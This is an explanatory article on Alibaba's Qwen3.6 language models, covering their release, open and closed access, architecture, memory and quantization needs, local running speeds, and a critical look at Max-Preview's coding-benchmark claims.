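# The closed and open-weight models of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family

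## What did Alibaba release in April 2026, and which models can be downloaded?

In April 2026, the Chinese technology company Alibaba released Qwen3.6, a family of large language models, which are programs that generate text and computer code. Anyone can download two of the four main models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B, and run them on their own machines. The other two, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, run only on Alibaba's servers. Alibaba presented Max-Preview as the most capable of the four.

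Alibaba's Qwen team develops the models. In April 2026, Alibaba Cloud said the company had open-sourced more than 400 Qwen models since 2023, and that users had downloaded them over a billion times and built more than 200,000 derivative models. Newer generations have followed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes Qwen3.7-Max as closed, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max under a custom licence.

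### What it means to download a model

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. When people count weights, they usually call them parameters, so the "27B" in Qwen3.6-27B means 27 billion parameters. Anyone with the weights file can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's involvement.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file containing its weights. Alibaba puts these files on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two websites that distribute models. If a model is closed, its developer keeps the weights private and other people can only use it as a hosted service. Programs use hosted models through an API, which accepts requests, returns the model's answers and meters usage for billing. Alibaba's API service is Model Studio, called Bailian in China. People who only want to chat can use the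 Qwen Studio website. Alibaba also offers hosted versions of its open models for customers who would rather not run them themselves.

Alibaba calls both downloadable models "fully open-source" in its announcements. It offers the weights for download, and "open-weight" is the safer term because it doesn't imply anything about the training data or code.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and providers charge per token. Alibaba Cloud's guide *Models* (2026) equates a million tokens with about 750,000 English words, or eight to ten novels. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. The conversation so far, any documents or program files the user has supplied, and the text the model is producing must all fit inside it.

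The two open models use their parameters differently. Qwen3.6-27B is a dense model, so it uses all 27 billion parameters to produce every token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Many of its parameters are divided into groups called "experts", and the model selects only a few of these groups for each token. As its name indicates, it has 35 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. That is about a ninth as many as the 27B uses. The active count largely determines how much computation a token requires, but all 35 billion parameters normally have to be in memory because the next token may use different experts.

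Alibaba promoted the whole family mainly for agentic coding, in which a model works through many steps instead of just answering a question with a piece of code. It plans a change, edits the files, runs commands and reacts to results such as a failed test. This work can go on for hours and quickly fill a context window.

### The order of release

Alibaba first released a closed model, Qwen3.6-Plus. Alibaba Cloud (2026) introduced it in a press release from Hangzhou dated 2 April, two months after the previous generation, Qwen3.5. The company also planned to build the model into its own products, the Qwen App and Wukong, a platform on which businesses automate tasks with AI agents. At the end of the accompanying technical post, *Qwen3.6-Plus*, Alibaba Cloud promised to open-source "smaller-scale variants" in the coming days, but made no such promise about Plus itself.

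Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the first open-weight model of the generation, two weeks later, on 16 April. This is the best-supported date, since LLM Stats' *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* gives it and Alibaba's own hosted version of the model includes it in its name. ApX's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B* gives 15 April, but also wrongly lists all 35 billion parameters as active. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026) places the release three days before Max-Preview, which means 17 April.

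Max-Preview followed on 20 April. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview*, described it as an early look at the company's "next proprietary model", still under active development, and reported that it had the top score on six coding benchmarks. Alibaba Cloud also uses "preview" for a class of hosted models on trial, which it can withdraw at shorter notice than its stable ones. The announcement described API access both as available and as "coming soon". By 24 April the model was in Alibaba Cloud's list of hosted models.

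Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B, the last of its April releases, on 22 April. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3.6-27B*, describes the model's size as the one "the community has been asking for most". The announcement also includes Plus and Max-Preview in the "Qwen3.6 open-source family", while noting that they are accessible by API. That label is misleading because Alibaba has not published the weights of either model.

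A fifth name, Qwen3.6-Flash, refers to the hosted version of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, not to a separate model. When Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it told developers that they could download the weights or call the model through the API as "qwen3.6-flash".

The downloadable weights do not come with every feature of the Flash service. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.6-flash* lists a context window of a million tokens and support for context caching, which lets a customer reuse a long passage without paying full price each time. Alibaba also hosts the same model under the name Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.6-35b-a3b* lists that version with a window of 262,144 tokens and no caching.

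### The four models side by side

| | Qwen3.6-Plus | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released (2026) | 2 April | 16 April | 20 April | 22 April |
| Access | Hosted only | Download, or hosted (also as Qwen3.6-Flash) | Hosted only | Download, or hosted |
| Licence | Proprietary | Apache 2.0 | Proprietary | Apache 2.0 |
| Size | Undisclosed | 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion active (MoE) | Undisclosed | 27 billion parameters (dense) |
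| Context window, in tokens | 1 million | 262,144, extendable to about 1.01 million; 1 million as Flash | 256k | 262,144, extendable to about 1.01 million |
| Accepted inputs | Text, images, video | Text, images, video | Text only | Text, images, video |

Both open Qwen3.6 models use the Apache 2.0 licence, according to the project's instructions for Qwen3.6, which OproAI reproduces. This widely used software licence permits commercial use.

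Max-Preview, the model that Alibaba recommends for the hardest reasoning, accepts the fewest kinds of input. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares AI models, lists text as the model's only input in *Qwen3.6 Max Preview*. Both open models also take images and video, as does Plus, according to Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.6-plus*. A developer could give either of the free downloads a screenshot of a broken web page and have it repair the code, but someone would have to describe the screenshot in words for Max-Preview.

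Max-Preview does not have the longest context window either. Alibaba's documentation lists it as "256k", which is in practice the same as the open models' 262,144 tokens (256 × 1,024) and roughly a quarter of what Plus offers. The open models handle 262,144 tokens natively, and this can be extended with YaRN, a technique that adjusts how a model represents the positions of tokens so that it can handle longer texts. Qwen's model card for the 27B, the description that accompanies the weights, gives an upper limit of 1,010,000 tokens after extension, and NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* gives practically the same limit for the MoE model.

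On 24 April, Alibaba Cloud listed built-in tools such as web search and a code interpreter for Plus and Flash, but not for Max-Preview. Developers could still build agents on Max-Preview, which could call tools they had programmed, but they had to supply the search engine or interpreter themselves. The company recommends starting with Plus for most purposes and for large codebases, trying Flash to reduce costs, and choosing Max-Preview, at a higher price, for the strongest reasoning.

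### How large is Max-Preview?

Alibaba has not disclosed how many parameters Max-Preview has, as Artificial Analysis notes. The same is true of Plus, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 Plus*. Several contradictory figures for Max-Preview are circulating nonetheless.

Some reports gave Qwen3.6-Max-Preview 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, but nothing in Alibaba's announcement of the model supports these figures. *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* (van Weelie, 2026), an article written for the company DataNorth the day after the release, attributes the model's low running cost to its small number of active parameters. The figures are those of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Alibaba had released only days earlier. They may have been mixed up because news reports at the time, such as CnTechPost's, often covered both models together. The figures also fit poorly with Alibaba's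 product range, in which the 35B model, under the name Flash, is the cheaper option and Max-Preview the expensive one.

Other writers assumed a far larger model. AgentWiki's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* gives an estimate of 600 to 700 billion parameters, and guesses elsewhere run to a trillion. That size would be less surprising for a company's top model, but AgentWiki's entry is weak evidence for it. The entry compares its estimate with the 397 billion parameters of "the previous Qwen3.6", but that number belongs to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model from the previous generation. It also describes Max-Preview as multimodal, although the model takes only text.

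Max-Preview's size is therefore unknown. Without that figure, outsiders cannot work out what hardware the model would need if Alibaba published it, or how much of any advantage over the open models comes from better training rather than more parameters.

### What the models have in common

Developers use the closed and open models in much the same way. Each has a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. This tends to help with mathematics, debugging and planning, but it uses more tokens and takes longer. Both open models can also answer directly, using the same weights. On the hosted service, developers turn thinking on with a setting in each request. Alibaba Cloud lists a maximum thinking length of about 128,000 tokens for Max-Preview and Flash, and about 80,000 for Plus.

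Qwen3.6 also added an option called preserve_thinking, which keeps the model's reasoning from all earlier turns in the conversation. By default, according to Alibaba Cloud, the system keeps only the reasoning that the model produces while handling the user's latest message. The previous questions and answers remain, but the model has to work out again whatever it had established while reaching those answers. AI Beat (2026) singles this out as the reason to pay attention to the feature.

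Suppose a developer asks the model to fix a login bug. The model considers three possible causes, rules out two and fixes the third. The developer then reports that the bug still appears on mobile phones. By default, the model's context still contains the first request, the edits and its final answer, but not its reasons for ruling out the other two causes, unless it stated them in that answer, so it may investigate those causes again. With the option on, the context also keeps those reasons.

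Alibaba Cloud recommends the option, which is off by default, for agentic tasks. The company says full reasoning makes decisions more consistent and can often lower the total number of tokens because the model repeats less work, but it gives no measurements of either effect. Preserved reasoning also takes up room in the context window, and the model has to process it again with each new request. When Alibaba hosts the 35B model under its own name, a single chain of reasoning can be up to 131,072 tokens long, exactly half of the window. Most are much shorter, but in a long session the saving from less repetition has to outweigh the growing length of the record.

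All four models support preserve_thinking. On Alibaba's service, users set it in the request. For downloaded models, AI Beat reports that the setting is in the chat template, which turns a conversation into the single stream of text that the model processes, so whoever runs the model controls it directly.

The models also share the same interfaces. Much existing software is written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and Model Studio accepts requests in both companies' formats. A developer can use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with a Qwen model by changing the server address, access key and model name. The sample programs that Alibaba published with the four announcements differ essentially only in the model name.

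Downloaded models can also be used through an OpenAI-compatible interface. The Qwen instructions that OproAI reproduces show how to set one up on the user's own computer by running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with vLLM, a program for running language models. Sample code for SGLang, a similar program, uses OpenAI's standard software library to send the model a picture. A company can therefore switch a product between Max-Preview and an open model without rewriting most of its code. It would still have to check that the new model does the job well enough, and a product that relies on images could not move to Max-Preview.

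## How do the two open models work, and what hardware do they need?

Both open models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. A transformer sends every token through a stack of layers. Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 40. Alibaba Cloud's model cards list the layers' dimensions, which can be used to calculate how much memory the models need and estimate how fast they can generate text.

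Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the MoE model, has the same layout as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as a user noticed in *Architectural Comparison*, a Hugging Face discussion thread about the model. Any differences between the two generations are therefore in the weights and come from training.

### One token's path through each model

The software splits a request into tokens from a vocabulary of about 248,000. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. The vector has 5,120 numbers in the 27B and 2,048 in the 35B-A3B. If the request includes an image, a separate part of the model called the vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors of the same length, and the model's layers process them alongside the text.

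Each layer changes the vector in two steps. It first brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "page" reflects the word "login" before it. A feed-forward network then processes the vector without reference to any other token. The layer adds the result of each step to the vector and passes the vector on. After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. The software picks a token according to these scores, appends it to the text, and sends it through the same layers to get the next one.

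In both models, three out of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, and the fourth uses full attention. The 27B has 16 of these four-layer groups, for a total of 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 full-attention layers. The 35B-A3B has ten groups, for a total of 30 Gated DeltaNet layers and 10 full-attention layers.

The models differ mainly in the second step. Each layer of the 27B has one large feed-forward network, and every token goes through all of it. Each layer of the 35B-A3B has 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that selects which ones to use. In the independent diagram *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture*, the router gives each expert a score for the current token and converts the scores into proportions. It then keeps the eight highest and rescales them to add up to one. Those eight experts process the vector, and the layer adds up their outputs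 in those proportions. A further shared expert processes every token. The router in each layer makes a new selection from that layer's experts.

Based on the dimensions in the model card, each expert consists of three tables of 2,048 × 512 weights, or about 3.1 million parameters. With 256 experts in each of 40 layers, the routed experts hold about 32 billion of the model's 35 billion parameters. A token uses nine experts in each layer, which total only 1.1 billion parameters across all 40 layers. Every token also uses the attention and Gated DeltaNet layers and the output layer that scores the vocabulary, which hold most of the other active parameters.

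### How linear attention saves memory

In a full-attention layer, each token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then mixes their values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. This lets a model find the exact name of a function that appeared 100,000 tokens earlier. To avoid recalculating the old keys and values for every new token, the software stores them in the KV cache. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read all of it to generate the next token.

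A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps no such list. It condenses everything it has processed into a "state", a set of tables of fixed size, and updates them with each token. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026), a paper on the later Qwen3.8-27B, which has the same mix of layers, gives the update rule:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

Here S is the state, k is the token's key and v is its value. The product Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ is the value the state currently returns for that key. The layer subtracts this product from the new value and writes the difference to the state. The number β sets how strongly the layer writes, and α sets how much of the old state it keeps.

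Suppose a program sets a timeout to 30 seconds and later changes it to 60. A simpler linear-attention layer would store the 60 without removing the 30, then return a blend of the two. Subtracting the old value first lets a layer replace the 30 with the 60.

The state stays the same size however long the text is. In the 27B, each Gated DeltaNet layer has 48 tables of 128 × 128 numbers. The configuration file in Hugging Face's *Duplicate from Qwen/Qwen3.6-27B* sets their precision at 32 bits, so the state takes about 3 MB per layer and 151 MB for all 48 layers. The cache of a single full-attention layer becomes larger than the state of a DeltaNet layer after 768 tokens.

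The drawback is that a fixed amount of space cannot hold every detail of a long text. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, acknowledges that this makes specific information hard to retrieve. Its hybrid models therefore added attention over a sliding window of recent tokens. Alibaba instead gave every fourth layer full attention, which can reach any token in the context window.

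Only these full-attention layers need a growing cache, so its size is:

cache in bytes = 2 × full-attention layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Heads are parallel units within an attention layer that each find different matches, and the head dimension is the length of each head's vectors. Alibaba also saves memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. The 27B has 24 query heads and 4 key-value heads, and the 35B-A3B has 16 and 2.

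At the usual 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, the full window of 262,144 tokens needs:

- **27B:** 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 × 262,144 = 17.2 billion bytes, or 17.2 GB
- **35B-A3B:** 2 × 10 × 2 × 256 × 2 × 262,144 = 5.4 billion bytes, or 5.4 GB

If every layer used full attention, the figures would be four times as high, at 68.7 GB for the 27B and 21.5 GB for the 35B-A3B.

The formula's results exactly match two figures from logs that a user posted on the forum Hacker News. The logs came from llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on personal computers. The program set aside 5,120 MiB (5.4 GB) for the cache at the 35B-A3B's full window, and 3,072 MiB for 49,152 tokens of the 27B. Users can roughly halve the cache by storing it at 8 bits. Another user measured 8.7 GB for the 27B's full window with an 8-bit cache.

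People who run short of memory can also use a smaller context window, but Alibaba Cloud advises keeping at least 128K tokens because the models use long contexts for thinking. At 128K tokens, the 16-bit cache takes 8.6 GB for the 27B and 2.7 GB for the 35B-A3B.

### How much memory the weights take

Alibaba publishes the weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each, so 27 billion parameters take about 54 GB and 35 billion take about 70 GB. The 27B model's files total 55.6 GB because its name rounds the parameter count down.

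Few personal computers have that much memory available to the graphics chip, so most people run a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A common method divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a shared scale. If the weights in a block lie between −0.7 and 0.7, for example, the scale could be 0.1. The file stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7, which fits into four bits. A weight of 0.34 becomes 3, which the software reads back as 0.3, a rounding error of 0.04.

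At exactly four bits per weight, the 27B would take 13.5 GB and the 35B-A3B 17.5 GB. Published files are larger because they also contain scaling factors and usually keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision. In NVFP4, a 4-bit format that recent NVIDIA chips support directly, every 16 weights share an 8-bit scaling factor, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per weight. A popular 4-bit file of the 27B is 16.8 GB. kyaky's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-NVFP4* lists four builds of the 35B-A3B that range from 22.5 to 24.7 GB.

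| Memory | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | about 54 GB | about 70 GB |
| Weights at 8 bits | about 27 GB | about 35 GB |
| Published 4-bit files | 16.8 GB | 22.5 to 24.7 GB |
| Cache for 262,144 tokens, 16 bits | 17.2 GB | 5.4 GB |
| 4-bit file plus full cache | 34.0 GB | 27.9 to 30.1 GB |

The MoE model, 35B-A3B, has larger weights than the 27B but a smaller cache, so it needs less memory once the context is long enough. With 4-bit weights and a 16-bit cache, that point is somewhere between 125,000 and 175,000 tokens, depending on which MoE file the user picks.

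The programs that run the models also need working memory. In *Qwen3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, Migdał (2026) ran both models at 8 bits on a MacBook. The 27B used 28 GB with MLX, Apple's software for running models, and 41 GB with llama.cpp. The 35B-A3B used 37 GB and 44 GB, respectively.

### What quantization costs in quality

Quantizing the 27B loses little quality down to about four bits per weight. Migdał's *Do Qwen3.6 27B quantizations break the pelican?* compares files ranging from 9.6 GB, at about two bits per weight, to the 54.7 GB original. An 8-bit version's most likely token matched the original's 99.3% of the time. The original solved 70.8% of 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and all versions with four or more bits per weight did about as well.

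Scores for the 3-bit versions depended on how the file was made. One 13.8 GB version solved 73.3% of the problems, while a 12.6 GB version solved 54.2%. The 13.8 GB version solved just three more problems than the original, too few to show that quantization helped. Migdał found that a version's KL divergence, a measure of how much its token probabilities differ from the original's, predicted its score better than its file size did. The 2-bit versions were clearly worse. When another model judged pairs of drawings without being told which version had made them, the smallest file lost about 19 times out of 20 against an average version.

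Quantization affects factual knowledge in a similar way. In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał tested 55 quantized versions of the 27B on 1,400 trivia questions. Versions larger than about 20 GB, at five bits or more, were as accurate as the original. Accuracy dropped at three bits and fell more steeply at two, with the most obscure facts lost first. Migdał points out that this matters for programmers too, because programming depends on many details of software packages that a model cannot work out by reasoning.

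Agentic coding may be more sensitive, but the evidence is mixed. NVIDIA (2026) compared its own 4-bit version of the 27B with an 8-bit version on nine tests, and no score changed by more than half a point. One of these tests had the model use tools over many steps to solve a simulated customer's telephone problems. The picture was less favourable when Red Hat AI's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B NVFP4* compared a 4-bit version of the MoE model with the 16-bit original:

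| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| Short programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 77.3 | 74.7 |
| Tool use over several turns (BFCL) | 62.3 | 58.1 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.8 | 50.2 |

The largest losses were in the kind of work Alibaba promotes the models for. Small errors may add up over many steps, which a test with short answers would not reveal. But Red Hat describes its version as preliminary, and it used a different method and different tests from NVIDIA, so these results do not show that the MoE model tolerates quantization less well than the 27B. Migdał also tried the 27B on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and found no clear effect, but this was a weak test because many runs hit a time limit. Anyone who wants a 4-bit model for agentic coding should try it on their own tasks first.

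Quantizing the Gated DeltaNet layers is a special concern because each update builds on the previous state, so a small error could in principle grow over tens of thousands of tokens. For this reason Red Hat left these layers unquantized in its 4-bit version, and kyaky kept them at 8 bits. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* suggests that this caution may be unnecessary. Its 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B quantizes these layers too, and its scores on six sets of tests matched the 16-bit model's to within random variation. Qwen3.6-27B has the same number of these layers, so a similar approach might make its files smaller too.

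### Why the larger model writes faster

To write a token, the chip has to read every active weight from memory. For a single user, this takes much longer than the arithmetic that follows. The speed limit therefore depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that the chip can read per second:

maximum tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

With a memory bandwidth of 1,000 GB per second, the 27B can generate at most about 60 tokens a second using the 16.8 GB file. The 35B-A3B takes up more memory but reads only about 3 billion active weights per token. At four bits each, these weights take up 1.5 GB, so the limit is about 670 tokens a second.

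Long contexts lower both limits, because the chip also has to read the cache. With a full context window and a 16-bit cache, the 27B has to read 34 GB per token, which lowers its limit to about 29 tokens a second. The 35B-A3B has to read about 6.9 GB per token, which lowers its limit to about 145 tokens a second.

In practice, the MoE model's speed advantage is smaller than its theoretical maximum suggests. At 8 bits on Migdał's M5 Max MacBook, the 27B generated 18 tokens a second and the 35B-A3B generated 93. The 35B-A3B was about five times as fast, although it has only about a ninth as many active weights. These speeds imply that the laptop read about 520 GB of weights a second for the 27B but only about 280 GB for the 35B-A3B. When there are fewer weights to read, fixed overhead such as running the routers and starting each calculation takes up a larger share of the time.

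Users have reported speeds for other machines. In a Hacker News comment (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reported nearly 26 tokens a second with the 16.8 GB file of the 27B, on an Apple computer with 128 GB of memory that he identified as an M5 Pro. The table adds figures from other users, whose settings varied.

| Hardware | 27B, tokens per second | 35B-A3B, tokens per second | Reported by |
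|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 Max, 8-bit | 18 | 93 | Migdał |
| Apple M5 Pro, 4-bit | 26 | – | Hacker News |
| AMD R9700, 32 GB | about 20 | about 80 | Hacker News |
| AMD Strix Halo | 5 to 7 (estimate) | 34.5 with 131,000 tokens of context | Hacker News |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090, 6-bit | 50 with 123,000 tokens of context | – | Migdał, quoting a user |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, 4-bit | – | 170 to 224 | kyaky |

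The R9700 figures are one owner's rule of thumb for models of these sizes. The Strix Halo, a chip for small computers, has a processor and graphics unit that share up to 128 GB of memory. That is more than enough for either model, but the memory's bandwidth is only 256 GB per second, which would limit even the 4-bit file of the 27B to at most about 15 tokens a second.

Serving several users at once makes better use of the hardware, because the card can read weights once and use them for several requests. kyaky measured a total of 1,422 to 1,646 tokens a second with 16 simultaneous requests to the 35B-A3B on the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, which is seven to nine times the speed of a single request. One reason the gain is less than 16 times may be that different requests need different experts, so the card has more weights to read.

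Reading a prompt, unlike writing an answer, depends more on computing power than on bandwidth, because the chip can process many prompt tokens together. On a Strix Halo, one user measured a reading speed of 214 tokens a second when the 35B-A3B already had about 128,000 tokens in its context. At that speed, reading another 10,000 tokens of program files would delay the reply by about 47 seconds.

### Multi-token prediction

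Normally the model writes one token each time the chip reads the weights, but multi-token prediction (MTP) can produce several. Both models have a small component that Alibaba trained to guess the tokens that come after the next one. The main model checks these guesses in one pass, keeps them up to the first one it rejects, and continues from there. If the model has just written "if user is", the component might guess "None" and a colon. When both guesses are right, this saves two passes. Because the main model checks every guess, the method should not make the answers worse.

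Guessing tokens ahead works because checking three tokens takes little longer than writing one when most of the time goes into reading the model's weights. In its instructions for vLLM, Alibaba Cloud suggests guessing two tokens at a time.

On the M5 Max, MTP raised the 27B's speed from 18 to 32 tokens a second, a gain of nearly 80%, and used about 1 GB more memory. The 35B-A3B gained only 13%, from 93 to 105. Much of the difference is probably due to the 35B-A3B's routers, which can send each token to a different set of eight experts. Checking three tokens together may therefore require reading up to three times as many expert weights as checking one. In the 27B, all tokens use the same weights.

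MTP may also explain why, in Migdał's comparison of quantized files, the 27B ran at roughly 24 to 36 tokens a second on the same laptop whatever the file size, although the largest file was almost six times as big as the smallest. Migdał argues that the chip has to unpack the weights to 16 bits before calculating with them, so quantization saves memory but not time. That could account for the small gain from the smallest files, but not for the speed of the largest. Generating 24 tokens a second from a 54.7 GB file, one token per pass, would require reading about 1,300 GB a second, two and a half times what the laptop achieved in the earlier test without MTP. The test was therefore probably run with MTP on, and it does not contradict the bandwidth rule.

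The same caution applies to Migdał's speeds for data-center hardware. Running a 12 GB, 2-bit version of the 27B model, the MacBook generated 30 tokens a second, an NVIDIA L40S generated 94 and an NVIDIA H100 generated 112.

Some quantized files lack a working MTP component. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B W4A16*, the description of a quantized file, warns that common conversion software does not load the component and so omits it from the new file. The model still runs and MTP appears to be on, but the main model accepts none of the guesses, so the user gains no speed. Red Hat's conversion script prevents this by copying the component separately.

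### Which machine suits which model

A graphics card with 24 GB of memory suits the 27B better than the 35B-A3B. The 27B's 16.8 GB file and an 8-bit cache for 128K tokens together take about 21 GB, which leaves a little working memory. The smallest 4-bit file of the 35B-A3B would nearly fill the card by itself. The user could instead keep some of that model's experts in the computer's main memory and run them on the processor. Users on Hacker News say this slows an MoE model less than moving whole layers off the card slows a dense model.

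Either model is practical with 32 GB. One RTX 5090 owner barely fitted a 4-bit version of the 35B-A3B with its full context window onto the card. Another ran a 6-bit version of the 27B with about 123,000 tokens of context, storing the cache at 4 bits to make room. The 35B-A3B better suits someone who needs the full window and a 16-bit cache, since the 27B would need 34 GB even with 4-bit weights.

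Apple computers let the graphics chip use the main memory, so a laptop can hold a larger model than most graphics cards can. Willison and Migdał both say the 4-bit 27B should run on a Mac with 32 GB. A Mac with 48 GB can hold either model at 8 bits, so the choice between them then depends on speed and quality. Migdał prefers the 27B's code despite the wait, which can be long in thinking mode. With MTP on the M5 Max, the 27B takes about five minutes to generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning, while the 35B-A3B takes just over a minute and a half.

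The 35B-A3B is the better choice for machines with a lot of slow memory, such as the Strix Halo or NVIDIA's DGX Spark, which has a bandwidth of 273 GB per second. These machines have the extra space its experts need, but they would run the 27B uncomfortably slowly.

A company that wants to serve many users can fit either model, at 8 bits with a full window, on a single 80 GB data-center card. The vLLM project's recipe confirms this for the 35B-A3B, the MoE model. At 16 bits, the recipe lists two H100s or one H200, which has more memory than an H100. Alibaba's sample commands spread each model across eight GPUs, but the memory figures show that neither model needs that many for a single user.

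The 27B runs on personal hardware. Georgi Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp, reported in June 2026 that he had been using it almost daily for small coding tasks, on either an Apple M2 Ultra or an RTX 5090 (quoted in Willison, 2026). These machines can also run its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026. It has the same number of parameters and mix of layers, so it should need about the same amount of memory.

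## Does Max-Preview's claim to lead six coding benchmarks hold up?

Alibaba's case for Max-Preview rested mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. In its announcement, Alibaba Cloud ranked the model first on six coding benchmarks. Four came from outside the company (SciCode, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro), and two were its own (QwenWebBench and QwenClawBench).

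The claim was true at most among the models in Alibaba's own comparison. On SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, other companies had already published higher scores for newer models that Alibaba left out. Independent testers found Max-Preview to be a strong model but not the leader.

### What the six tests measure

In most of these tests the model works as an agent through a scaffold, software that lets it run commands or edit files and returns the results. The score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. For example, if the scaffold cuts off long error messages, even a good model may never receive the line that explains the failure.

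The data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to resemble professional work on large programs. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, explain that the model receives an entire codebase and a description of a bug or missing feature, and must write a patch, a set of edits to the code. Automated tests then check that the patch solves the problem without breaking what worked before. The original programmers' solutions changed an average of 107 lines across about four files, and some tasks could take days for a professional to complete. Alibaba reported that Max-Preview solved 57.3% of the tasks.

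Scale AI published 731 of its 1,865 tasks and kept the rest private. The public tasks come from open-source projects whose licences make it legally awkward for companies to train closed models on the code. Of the private tasks, 276 come from code that Scale AI bought from startups. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of the startup tasks. A score on the public set, like Alibaba's, may therefore overstate how well a model does on a company's own code.

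Max-Preview scored 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that a model completes by typing commands. The tasks include compiling a program, training a small model and repairing a badly configured system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that people wrote and checked every task by hand. Each task comes with an isolated software environment, a reference solution and a program that tests whether the model has achieved the goal. The academic team that created the benchmark also supplies a standard scaffold, Terminus 2. According to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the model uses this scaffold to send keystrokes to a terminal window that stays open, so it can see what each command did before choosing the next.

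SkillsBench measures how well agents use "Skills", folders of written instructions for a type of work, sometimes with scripts or examples. A Skill for analysing earthquake recordings might explain which filters to apply and in what order. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt each task with and without the relevant Skills and graded the results with automatic tests. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. "Coding benchmark" is a loose description of SkillsBench, because only 16 of its 87 tasks are software engineering. The others include natural science, finance and office work.

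SciCode, published in 2024, tests scientific programming with 80 problems from the natural sciences, split into 338 steps. The model writes a Python function for each step, and the test compares its output with known results.

Alibaba based QwenClawBench on the kinds of requests people make of agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that carries out tasks on a user's computer. A public version on Qwen's leaderboard has 100 tasks in eight domains. Programs grade some answers, and Anthropic's Claude grades others against a list of criteria. Some tasks use both methods, and Claude's marks count only if the answer reaches a minimum score on the programs' checks.

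QwenWebBench is Alibaba's test of how well a model can program the front end of a website or app, which is the part users see. The model builds web pages, games, charts, animations and the like from requests in English or Chinese. Software displays the result, and another AI model judges both the code and how the result looks. Alibaba converts these judgements into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other.

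### Which rivals Alibaba chose

According to Hacker News commenters, Alibaba's chart compared Max-Preview with Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai. They complained that Opus 4.5 was out of date and that the chart had no OpenAI model. A review published the next day by Build Fast with AI, a company that runs AI workshops, also concluded that Alibaba had compared Max-Preview with Opus 4.5 on most of the tests.

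Anthropic had released two newer versions by then. Opus 4.7 was only four days old, so Alibaba may not have had time to test it. But Opus 4.6 had been available since February, and Anthropic had published its scores.

The table below compares Max-Preview with models that were available on 20 April, including Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that day. The Opus 4.5 scores come from the model card for Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba Cloud published two days later. The other scores come from each model's own developer.

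| Model | SWE-bench Pro (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 75.1 |
| **Qwen3.6-Max-Preview** | **57.3** | **65.4** |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reported by Alibaba) | 57.1 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 65.4 |

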